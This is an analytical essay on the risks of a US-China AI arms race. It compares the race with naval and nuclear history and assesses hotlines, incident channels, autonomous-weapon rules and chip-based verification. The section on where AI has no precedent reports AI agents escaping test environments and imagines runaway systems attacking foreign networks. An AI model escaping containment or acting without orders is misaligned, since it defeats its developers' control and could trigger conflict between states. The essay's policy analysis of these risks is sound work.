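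Historical comparisons should also include rivalries that ended peacefully. Britain and France competed to build ironclad warships from the late 1850s but never fought over it. Argentina, Brazil and Chile competed to buy battleships before the First World War and did not fight each other either.

The absence of war between the superpowers during the Cold War does not prove that the danger was small. If the chance of war had been 5 per cent a year, the world would still have had about a one in ten chance of getting through 45 years without one. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that Cold War proxy conflicts carried a high risk of war between the superpowers, which leaders sometimes barely managed to contain. They credit this containment partly to direct communication and to having hours to decide, and AI could weaken both safeguards.

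### Lessons from nuclear history

Researchers who study how to govern AI often look to nuclear technology for lessons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 English-language works that do so. It leaves out works that discuss the analogy without examining a nuclear case, and those that make no recommendations. These criteria suit a review of the lessons people have drawn, but they exclude many works by people who think there are none, so the review cannot settle whether the analogy is sound.

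The 43 works cover military strategy, international agreements, domestic safety rules and the early years of nuclear research. Several examine the physicist Leó Szilárd's attempts to keep fission research secret, or the failed Baruch Plan for international control of the bomb. Others compare advanced chips with uranium, or propose an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

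The IAEA proposal attracts the most criticism. Inspectors can measure uranium, but software is easy to copy and changes quickly, and private companies develop most of it. Governments also don't share a view of AI's dangers as they did of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. The comparison between chips and uranium has weaknesses too, because chips give off no radiation to detect and a released model can spread without them.

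Toby Ord's comparison with the Manhattan Project holds up better, because in both cases people who know the important ideas can pass them on. Soviet spies got the project's secrets despite strict security, and Ord expects similar leaks to keep rival AI teams close behind the leader.

Hatz argues that the nuclear analogy is useful even where the technologies differ, because it gives researchers a vocabulary for strategy, shows them which policies failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These are good reasons to study nuclear history, but a comparison can be useful in these ways and still be a poor guide to how rivals will behave. Hatz also notes that history happened only once, so nobody can check how it would have gone otherwise.

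### The race after HMS *Dreadnought*

In 1904 Britain had 39 battleships built or under construction, and Germany had 24. Two years later the Royal Navy launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which had ten 12-inch guns instead of the usual four and was about three knots faster than other battleships. It made every other battleship obsolete, including Britain's own. *Dreadnought, HMS* (Abbatiello, 2016) recounts that critics accused Admiral John Fisher of throwing away the British lead. Germany could now compete in building the new class of ship, since Britain had only one.

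Yet Britain stayed ahead. When war broke out, it had 29 of the new battleships and battlecruisers to Germany's 17, a ratio of 1.7 to one, up slightly from 1.6 to one in 1904. Brose (2014), in *Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament Policy*, points to money as one reason. In 1913 Britain spent £48.8 million on its navy, about twice as much as Germany, which also had to pay for a much larger army.

A breakthrough in AI could also make older systems obsolete and give the country in second place a chance to catch up. Whether it did would depend on its chips, researchers and money, just as the naval race depended on shipyards and taxes.

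Historians disagree about how far the naval race contributed to the First World War. Bönker (2015) writes in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* that the race was decided early and "did not cause the decision for war in 1914". But he thinks it created lasting distrust, and that losing it added to the German elite's panic about their country's place in the world. Without that panic, he thinks, Germany would not have taken such risks in July 1914.

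Brose gives the race a direct role in bringing Britain into the war. If Britain had stayed neutral, Germany and its possible allies might have had 31 modern battleships and battlecruisers against four French and Russian ones. Bönker is mainly concerned with why Germany risked a war, and Brose with why the war spread, so both could be right.

The losing side's reaction is more worrying. By October 1913 Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who had created the German battle fleet, feared that it would never catch up. According to a biographer whom Brose quotes, he thought Germany might have to gamble on war.

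### What the statistics show

Political scientists have tried to get beyond single cases by counting disputes. In 1979 Michael Wallace studied 99 serious disputes between major powers and found that 23 of the 28 that followed an arms race led to war, compared with only three of the other 71.

Critics soon found problems with his method. Wallace multiplied the two states' rates of growth in military spending, so a pair growing at 50 and 2 per cent would get the same score as a pair growing at 10 per cent each, even though the first pair is hardly in an arms race. He also counted each pair of enemies in the world wars separately, which turned two wars into many cases. In 1983, Paul Diehl could not reproduce the results. With his own measure he found a much smaller difference, based on only 12 disputes that followed a mutual build-up.

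Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, then tested different measures of arms races on different lists of disputes. She found a significant link between arms races and war every time, and removing the disputed cases from the world wars made little difference. The table gives one of her results, using Diehl's measure. The last row is a provisional count from newer data on rivals, in which a war means at least 1,000 deaths.

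| Count | Wars after an arms race | Wars without an arms race |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 disputes (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 12 disputes (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 disputes (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Rivals, newer data | 20 of 95 confrontations (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

In the last two rows, war was roughly three times as likely after an arms race, but about three-quarters of the disputes that followed one still ended without war.

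The link might also exist because hostile states are more likely both to arm and to fight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that very hostile pairs have 50 disputes, 30 of them after an arms race, and that 30 per cent of all 50 lead to war, with or without a race. Less hostile pairs have 200 disputes, 20 of them after a race, and 5 per cent of all 200 lead to war, again with or without a race. Across both groups, 20 per cent of disputes after a race lead to war, compared with 7.5 per cent of the others. These rates are close to the real figures, even though arms races have no effect in this example.

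Studies of disputes also miss any that an arms race prevented. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, dealt with this by identifying arms races between strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993, then checking whether disputes followed. They found that arms races were followed by more disputes and more wars. The link remained when they used a statistical model to allow for the possibility that hostility caused both the arming and the fighting.

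The finding by Gibler and colleagues counts against a War on the Rocks opinion article's claim that war is caused by the weakness of the attacked side and not by arms races. If mutual arming usually deterred attacks, they should have found fewer disputes. Their finding does not show that a country would be safer if it disarmed alone, because they studied rivals that were both arming.

It is harder to show that arms races cause wars. *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (Crescenzi and Diehl, 1998) called for tests of whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. Hostility between two governments could cause both, and no statistical model can fully measure it. The spending figures are also unreliable, as *Measuring Arms* (Barnum, Fariss and colleagues, 2025) warns. Almost three-quarters of the years that Gibler and colleagues studied came before nuclear weapons, so the averages may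 overstate the risk between states that could destroy each other.

### Is there an AI arms race?

Wallace defined an arms race as an abnormal rise in military spending by two or more roughly comparable rivals in response to each other. He put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 per cent and as much as 25. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, argues that the competition over AI does not meet this definition. The United States and China may be comparable rivals, but AI accounted for only about $5 billion, or 0.7 per cent, of an American defence budget of more than $700 billion in 2020. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at about 1 per cent and called the contest an "adoption competition".

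Military spending on AI has grown quickly from this small base. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 31 per cent a year. But an extra $1 billion barely changes the total defence budget, which is what Wallace measured. The 2021 request is also far below the $5 billion estimate for 2020, which suggests that definitions of military AI differ.

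Scharre is right about the usual definition, and Hatz reports that most scholars agree with him about AI as a whole. However, defence spending is a poor measure of danger, because private companies pay for most AI research, and a government could use a commercial model to find weaknesses in a rival's networks without visibly raising its defence budget.

Scharre thinks the competition is dangerous and prefers to call it a security dilemma. Each side might automate more of its forces to keep up with the other, until people could no longer control the pace of a war. Armed forces might also cut corners on testing, which can happen even without a race. Under schedule pressure, the developers of the American V-22 Osprey aircraft ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. The effect later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

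Belief in a race can also change what governments do. The scientists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb feared that Germany would get one first. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) argues that better intelligence in 1942 could have reduced the need for the Manhattan Project, and that without the project the Soviet Union could not have built its own bomb so soon. This is easier to say in hindsight. At the time, underestimating Germany's progress could have left Germany with the only bomb.

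American officials now talk of winning the AI race. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to "accelerate America's military AI dominance", according to the University of Notre Dame's Peace Policy. Some of the companies that warn of a race stand to profit from one. Transformer reports that Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, pushed for a larger Pentagon AI budget to counter China.

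### Electricity and the slow spread of power

Scharre thinks AI is more like electricity than like a missile. AI and electricity are both general-purpose technologies, which many industries can use. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that such technologies shift power by spreading slowly through a whole economy. The country that gains most is the one with enough ordinary engineers to put the technology to use, which may not be the country that invented it. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States spread new machine tools across many more industries and pulled ahead economically.

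Small differences in annual growth can add up to a large shift over decades. Scharre notes that between 1830 and 1890 output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany but rose only 7 per cent in Russia, a difference of only about one percentage point in annual growth. China's share of world manufacturing fell from about a third in 1790 to 6 per cent in 1900, while Europe's rose from about a quarter to 62 per cent.

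If AI follows this pattern, a lead of a few months in the best models will matter much less than how many firms, hospitals and army units learn to use them. A rival would also face no single moment when it had to attack or lose for good. But a slow shift can still be violent. European countries used their industrial strength to conquer much of the world, and by 1914 they occupied or controlled over 80 per cent of its land.

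AI might spread faster than electricity did. Factories had to install motors and rearrange their machines, whereas many offices can use a new model on the computers they already have. AI can also do some of the engineering work that Ding considers the main constraint on adoption. His theory therefore seems a better guide to manufacturing than to cyberattacks.

### Where AI has no close precedent

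Governments ordered the dreadnoughts and owned the first atomic bombs, but private companies develop the leading AI models and sell them to customers around the world. Private shipbuilders lobbied for bigger fleets before 1914, but few would have built battleships if their governments had stopped buying them. AI companies would still have customers if the United States and China settled all their differences, so better relations alone would not slow AI development.

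AI is also much easier to copy than a dreadnought was. A navy that stole the plans still needed a shipyard, steel and several years to build the ship, while a thief who copies a model needs only enough chips to run it. This makes a long monopoly less likely, which reduces the fear of permanent defeat that can lead to preventive war. But easy copying also lets more states and armed groups acquire dangerous capabilities, and Kempkey and colleagues expect smaller wars to spread knowledge of how to use them.

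Limiting AI would require a greater sacrifice than limiting battleships did, because AI also has civilian uses. Countries saved money by giving up battleships, but a country that gave up advanced AI might lose new medicines and economic growth as well as military strength.

The biggest difference from the past is that AI systems may themselves escape control. According to the Center for a New American Security, four leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, reported in summer 2026 that AI agents had broken out of the closed environments where the companies were testing their cybersecurity skills. A battleship could sink or a warhead explode by accident, but an AI system could also break into another country's computers without anyone ordering it to. If a runaway American or Chinese system attacked a government's networks, that government might reasonably assume that its rival had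 sent it.

Kempkey and colleagues suggest that war could make such an escape more likely, because armed forces in a hurry might use systems they could not fully control. They call this the most speculative part of their argument. But both governments would have reason to fear a runaway system whichever country built it, which would give them a reason to cooperate that Britain and Germany did not have over their battleships.

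## Agreements that give leaders more time and better information

An agreement between two governments that both fear runaway AI may reduce one danger and do nothing about another. For example, leaders can use a direct line between capitals to explain an accident, but they cannot use it to reassure a government that expects its rival to be unbeatable in five years.

| Danger | What leaders lack | Agreement that might help |
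|---|---|---|
| A crisis that moves too fast | A quick explanation from the rival | Hotline or incident channel |
| An accident that looks like an attack | Predictable behaviour | Rules for ships, aircraft and autonomous weapons |
| A wrong estimate of the rival's AI | Facts that both sides can check | Inspection, or hardware that reports how chips are used |
| Fear of being overtaken | A promise that will hold later | Visible restraint, or limits that both sides can verify |

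### The hotline of 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's letters took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy in full. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, which opened that August. It was a pair of teleprinters, machines that type out messages sent by cable. Officials preferred writing to speech because a leader could think before replying and because interpreters in a hurry make mistakes. Operators tested the link every hour, day and night.

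Leaders first used the hotline between Washington and Moscow in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when they exchanged about 20 messages. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson sent carrier aircraft towards it while Soviet ships were nearby, and told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over the hotline that the aircraft were only going to investigate. The hotline could carry threats just as quickly. Two days later Kosygin used it to threaten military action unless Israel stopped its advance in Syria, and Johnson moved his fleet closer.

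The hotline was little use when a government acted deliberately, because there was no misunderstanding to clear up. In December 1979 President Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, replied that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, which Carter did not believe.

### Rules for ships that meet at sea

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, and some crews practised attacks on the other side's ships. In May 1967 an American destroyer, the *Walker*, collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days. Five years later the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It required ships following others to stay far enough away to avoid a collision, and captains to signal their intentions. It banned crews from aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships,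 or shining searchlights at their bridges. Officers from both navies met every year to review complaints.

The agreement did not limit how many ships either navy had or where they could sail, which is probably why both could accept it. Dangerous encounters became less common afterwards. Better relations in the 1970s may partly explain this, but the yearly meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when relations were bad again.

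In February 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped the American warships *Yorktown* and *Caron* in the Black Sea. The Americans were sailing through waters that the Soviet Union claimed, to assert their right to be there. Rules for preventing accidents could not settle that dispute.

### What the two governments agreed in September 2026

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed under President Biden. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York, and American officials proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

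During President Xi's visit to Washington later that week, the US and Chinese governments committed to holding a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and setting up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

Each government published its own version. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, quotes both. The last row of the table comes from the two governments' accounts of a later meeting, in November.

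| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| Human control | People must take part in major military decisions | AI must always remain under human control |

The White House said that both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese government kept writing "AI" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). President Trump prefers to call AI of every kind "super intelligence", so the two governments' versions probably cover the same systems. A lawyer could still argue that an "SI incident" must involve a system far more capable than people, which would exclude almost everything likely to go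 wrong soon. Berkowitz also points out that nobody had explained which incidents were serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to report.

The governments also see the talks differently. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called them part of a "relationship of strategic stability" and said the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). He used "strategic stability" to mean steady relations in general.

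### What came of it by December

People involved in the Chinese negotiations said that time had been short in September and that the details would have to wait for November. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists these details. The two sides still had to define what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control. They also had to decide which incidents to report, how soon and in how much detail, and what would happen if one side failed to report.

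On 8 October a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman would not give a date for the meeting or say whether senior officials would attend, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. A month later Bessent told an American audience that the US government had begun work on a new round with China and that the two countries were setting up direct channels for warnings. The only detailed report of his remarks, from the Chinese service of the Russian state news agency Sputnik, does not make clear whether officials had met or were still preparing to. The channels were still unfinished in mid-November.

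After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that people should be involved in any major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for human control of AI but does not mention military decisions. If Bessent is right, the understanding would cover conventional war, which the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons did not. But the promise is weak, because it appears in only one government's account and neither side defined "major". Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what those were, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

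As far as is publicly known, the channel was still a plan on 5 December. Neither government had named a date or a delegation for the November exchange, or published any result. They also hadn't said who would staff the channel, what would trigger a warning or how quickly the other side must answer. Some of this may exist in private.

### Why this is not arms control

*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) argues for judging the September agreement as a set of confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and lower the risk of accidental escalation. Unlike arms control, the dialogue and the channel leave both countries free to develop any AI they like. They also do not alter the balance between the two countries, and they include no means of verification or enforcement.

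That modest aim suits two governments that want to win at AI and also fear it. Lonergan notes that a 2021 Chinese position paper warned that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation. China's government also worries about threats to Communist Party rule, so the two sides may mean different things by a security risk. Some Americans want more from the talks. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* cites Chris McGuire, a former official who would seek some constraints on both countries' AI, and Paul Triolo, an analyst who hopes for a mechanism with agreed red lines. The paper considers both goals too ambitious for the next phase.

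A working channel could still be useful. Suppose an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company, and Chinese officials think an accident and an attack equally likely. They expect that Washington would send a warning within an hour after 80 per cent of accidents, and a false warning calling the attack an accident after 20 per cent of attacks. A warning within the hour would then lower their estimate of the chance of an attack from 50 to 20 per cent, while silence would raise it to 80 per cent.

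A badly staffed channel could be worse than none, because officials would read meaning into a silence when nobody was on duty to reply. A warning also loses its value if Chinese officials think an attacker would be as likely to send one as an honest government, so it is worth building a record of honest reports early, even about minor incidents.

The two governments will also need rules for companies, because a private laboratory would usually be the first to know that its model had escaped and might hesitate to tell its own government, let alone China's. Placing the dialogue within the trade talks also means that a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt both, and the tariff truce was due to expire in January 2027.

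### Rules for autonomous weapons

Two uncrewed boats approaching each other at 40 knots each are about 12 seconds from colliding when they are 500 metres apart. No hotline works that fast, so each navy must build the right behaviour into the software before the boats leave port.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "autonomous incidents agreement" for such cases in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report for the Center for a New American Security. The agreement, modeled on the one from 1972, would set rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave near other forces, and governments could tell each other when they planned to use such systems in disputed areas. Horowitz and Scharre also suggested keeping autonomous vehicles out of some areas and marking them so that a captain would know nobody was on board to answer a radio call.

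Such an agreement is attractive because each side can check compliance from outside. A navy can measure how close a drone boat came without seeing its code. Inspecting the code might not help much, since a software update could change the boat's behaviour overnight.

Blame is harder to settle, because a government that ordered a drone boat to ram a foreign ship could say that the software had failed. Marking the boat as autonomous would make that excuse more believable. The agreement could make the owner responsible whatever the cause, and require governments to withdraw a type of vehicle after repeated failures. A government that repeatedly blamed software would then lose the use of those boats.

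### Showing restraint

When a government fears that a rival will soon have a decisive strategic advantage, rules for boats do not help, but the rival could try to show that it would not use its AI to leave others defenceless. In the earlier example, with the risk of nuclear war at 5 per cent, Chinese leaders would attack only if they thought their chance of becoming defenceless was above 30 per cent. If American restraint lowered their estimate from 40 to 20 per cent, they would no longer have a reason to attack, even though the American lead was as large as before.

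A promise alone would not be enough, because of the commitment problem. In a 1997 article on signalling, Fearon described two ways to make a promise more believable. A government can tie its hands, so that breaking its word later would harm it, or it can accept a loss now that a dishonest government would not accept.

The best precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union each accepted tight limits on missile defences that might have stopped the other's retaliation. Each side could use satellites to check that the other was complying, because the necessary radars were enormous and took years to build. The limits lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew after giving the required six months' notice. Six months was a useful warning when a defence took a decade to build, but it would be less useful in an agreement on AI, because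 companies can replace their best models in less time than that.

The United States could offer similar limits on the equipment that a disarming strike would need, such as interceptors in orbit or sensor networks near Chinese submarine bases. China could count these without inspecting American AI models. To cheat, the United States would have to design the equipment in secret and then build it very quickly, which becomes easier if AI speeds up manufacturing. A promise of restraint in cyberattack would be much less convincing, because China could not count methods for disabling its command systems. To prove that it had no such method, the United States would have to open its most secret programmes to inspection, and even then it could keep a copy elsewhere.

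Offers to share the benefits may not persuade a rival either. At Reykjavik in 1986, Reagan promised to share missile defence technology with the Soviet Union. Gorbachev answered that the Americans would not even share milking machines. Chinese officials could make much the same objection today, since the United States tightened its limits on chip exports again three weeks ago.

Restraint also has drawbacks. Interceptors that frighten China might also protect American cities from North Korea, and some American leaders would refuse to give up that protection to avoid a Chinese reaction they could not predict.

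### Limits that chips could verify

Chips are easier to control than models because they are physical objects and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Onni Aarne and James Petrie, 2025) examines what governments could do if every advanced AI chip came with a secure processor in an enclosure that revealed or resisted tampering. The processor would monitor the chip's activity. Under one kind of agreement, it would report whether the owner was following the rules. Under another, it would block forbidden work itself, and the parties would change the rules by sending updates they had digitally signed.

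Inspectors would not necessarily have to see the model. Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that chips occasionally record a short digital fingerprint of the model held in their memory. The developer would keep records of its training runs, and inspectors would check that the fingerprints from a random sample of chips matched those records. Sampling works well on chips that inspectors know about. If a country declared a million chips and misused 29,000 of them, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, a random check of 100 chips would include at least one misused chip about 95 per cent of the time.

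It does not work on chips that inspectors do not know about. The chips already in use, equivalent to about 20 million H100s in May 2026, have no such devices. If governments registered 99 per cent of them, the other 200,000 could still support nearly seven training runs of that size at once. A cheat could also tamper with the enclosure, disguise training as ordinary use, or find methods that get more out of the permitted computing. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a fixed limit would allow the equivalent of nine times as much computing after two years.

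Both governments would also have to trust the device. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chips, and an American-designed processor able to switch off Chinese data centres would alarm them far more. A joint design that both countries' engineers could take apart might be acceptable. But China would have to put the device in its own chips too, because it is buying few American ones. Bessent said in November that China had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip it is allowed to buy.

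Political support, like the hardware, is still a long way off. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Governments could begin by testing the technology at a few large data centres, without requiring anyone to rely on it for their security.

### What openness gives away

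In 1955 Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other photograph their territory from the air. Khrushchev rejected this as spying, but the photographs would also have shown how few bombers he had. A state that is behind may depend for its protection on its rival not knowing how weak it is.

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this problem affects arms control generally. Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may help their government in a war. If any access that would catch cheating would also reveal such information, no deal is possible, even if both sides would prefer one.

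AI inspections would show where the important data centres are, how they get their power and when the biggest training runs take place. This is most of what a rival would need to choose targets for sabotage. Incident reports carry a similar risk on a smaller scale. If an American model escaped by using an unknown flaw in common software, the details would help Chinese engineers stop it but also help Chinese hackers use the flaw elsewhere. The United States could warn China about the incident at once and withhold the technical details until it had repaired its own systems, but the delay might leave China exposed when it most needed the information.

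Secure hardware might ease the trade-off between verification and secrecy by reporting limited information, such as whether any training run had exceeded an agreed size, without revealing where it happened. It cannot remove the trade-off, because inspectors looking for undeclared chips still have to visit buildings that their owners want to keep private.

### When nobody answers

Telephone calls cannot slow a crisis if the other side does not answer them. In April 2001, after an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan, Chinese officials did not return the American ambassador's calls for hours. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister refused to speak to the American defence secretary, although their ministries had had a telephone link for fifteen years.

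The silence may be deliberate. A government that thinks a rival will take more risks if it has a safety net may prefer not to provide one, and it can also cancel talks as a punishment. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, take encouragement from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. They conclude that such talks last if they are regular, narrow and useful to both sides. China nonetheless called off the maritime meetings when relations were at their worst, after the speaker of the House of Representatives visited Taiwan in August 2022, and did not resume them until April 2024.

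Sceptics also fear that a rival will use talks to gain time or information. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and then secretly built the largest germ weapons programme in history. A dishonest government could similarly continue its own AI work while using talks to persuade the other side to slow down. Delegates can also learn a good deal from the other side's questions.

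These are strong objections to an unverified limit on AI, because a country that kept to the limit would fall behind one that cheated. They are weaker against an incident channel, which does not require either country to slow down and lets each decide what to reveal. The two governments can also test whether anyone will answer. Either could send a practice message at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and record how long a reply took. Operators of the 1963 hotline sent test messages every hour. If Chinese operators replied within minutes all year but stopped replying during a dispute over Taiwan, American officials would at least know not to count on the channel in a crisis.
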